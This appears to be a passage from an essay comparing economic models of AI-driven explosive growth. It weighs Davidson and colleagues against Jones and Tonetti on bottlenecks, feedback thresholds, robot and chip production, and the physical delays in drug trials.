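Davidson and colleagues get much faster growth by following what happens when AI speeds up research and production together. Their model has several research sectors, including software and computer hardware, as well as the production of ordinary goods and services. The feedback works as follows:

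1. AI takes over software research and improves AI models, so the same chips do more and better work.
2. AI workers do a small share of the tasks in every other sector, including research into chips.
3. This raises output and makes chips cheaper.
4. Part of the extra output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers.

Growth becomes explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold at just 13% of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. Growth rises sharply near that threshold, since automating 8% of tasks only doubles the long-run growth rate.

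In the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years, AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks elsewhere. That 5% is below the threshold, but fully automating one research sector can make up for the small share in the others. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods.

These results depend on an assumption about bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues set σ between tasks to 1, which means that enough AI work can always make up for scarce human work. To see how much this matters, suppose AI does tasks that account for 13% of output:

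| Increase in AI labour | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.35 times | 1.06 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 times | 1.06 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 6 times | 1.06 times |

At σ = 0.3, almost all of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in AI workers. The six-year figure is based on the assumption that weak links don't exist, so it can't be used to answer Jones and Tonetti. Davidson and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and they think bottlenecks are an important feature of the economics of AI.

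They also reply, much as Tadepalli does for AI research, that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario also ends in an explosion. The dispute is about how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks, especially the physical ones, and neither model measures that directly.

Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee fast growth. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy only just above it may take "many decades" to reach the singularity. A simple equation from Jones and Tonetti's appendix shows why. If an economy starts out growing at rate $g$, and Φ measures the strength of its feedback, with explosive growth whenever Φ is above 1, the time to reach infinity is

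$$t_\infty=\frac{1}{(\Phi-1)\,g}$$

An economy that starts at 2% growth with Φ at 1.5 takes a century to reach infinity. Getting there in six years would require a Φ of more than 9, which seems absurd. But if the starting point is software whose efficiency already triples every year, the growth rate $g$ is about 1.1 and a Φ of 1.15 is enough.

This comparison is rough because the real models have several sectors, but it suggests why the two papers disagree so much about timing. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the explosion starts in software, which already improves very fast, and at σ = 1 the benefits spread easily to everything else. Jones and Tonetti start from the slow growth of the whole economy. If weak links prevent rapid progress in software from spreading, Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast is the better guide to when AI will transform the world.

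### Robots and factories

General-purpose robots would remove many of the weak links, since most tasks that AI cannot do from a data centre are physical. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match a typical human worker around 2030 and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software already learns roughly as well as people do and mainly needs more data and compute, so the main obstacle is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. He expects that after 2030, limits such as energy will hold back growth more than shortages of human labour.

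This is one blogger's forecast. The claim about robot software is doubtful, because learning a skill in a demonstration is much easier than working reliably for years in thousands of different homes. But the post is right that the elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks stops mattering once people no longer do any of the scarce work.

A more ambitious version of the reply is that automated researchers would solve robotics themselves. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a prediction that "automated AI engineers" would remove all the remaining bottlenecks to automating everything. Such engineers would find robots easier to design than to produce. Suppose factories make 100,000 capable robots in the first year. If output doubles every year, it takes ten years to reach about 100 million a year. If robots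 help build more robot factories and output doubles every four months, it takes a little over three. However good the software is, the robots still have to be built, and each new factory also needs land, materials and electricity.

Chip factories pose a similar problem. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two most likely loops are also the ones that depend most on factories and construction. A short timeline requires those loops to be fast too, and the odds don't cover speed.

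### Delays without a number

None of these replies includes an estimate of how short the physical steps could get. For drugs, the missing estimate is the length of the shortest trial that would still reveal delayed side effects, given the best possible design and analysis. This will differ between diseases. An antibiotic trial may need only weeks of observation, while a gene therapy trial may need years because the therapy's effects can be permanent. For robots and chips, the missing estimate is the shortest time in which production could double if engineering talent were unlimited.

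Law is harder to treat as a fixed delay. A government that wanted AI-designed drugs quickly could approve them on less evidence, as governments have done in emergencies, and one afraid of AI could demand more. Chan and colleagues point out that even a vaccine that AI designs instantly has to be manufactured, distributed and given to each person individually. Those steps would take time under any law.

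Laboratories that use AI agents could at least show how much of the present delay is physical by logging how long each project spends choosing experiments, waiting for materials, running the experiments and analysing the results. If waiting and running already take up most of the calendar time, smarter models will help only by making some experiments unnecessary, and the logs would show whether the number of experiments per project is falling. ART would be a good place to start, because the first step took 21 hours and nobody yet knows how long it will take to find out what the system does.
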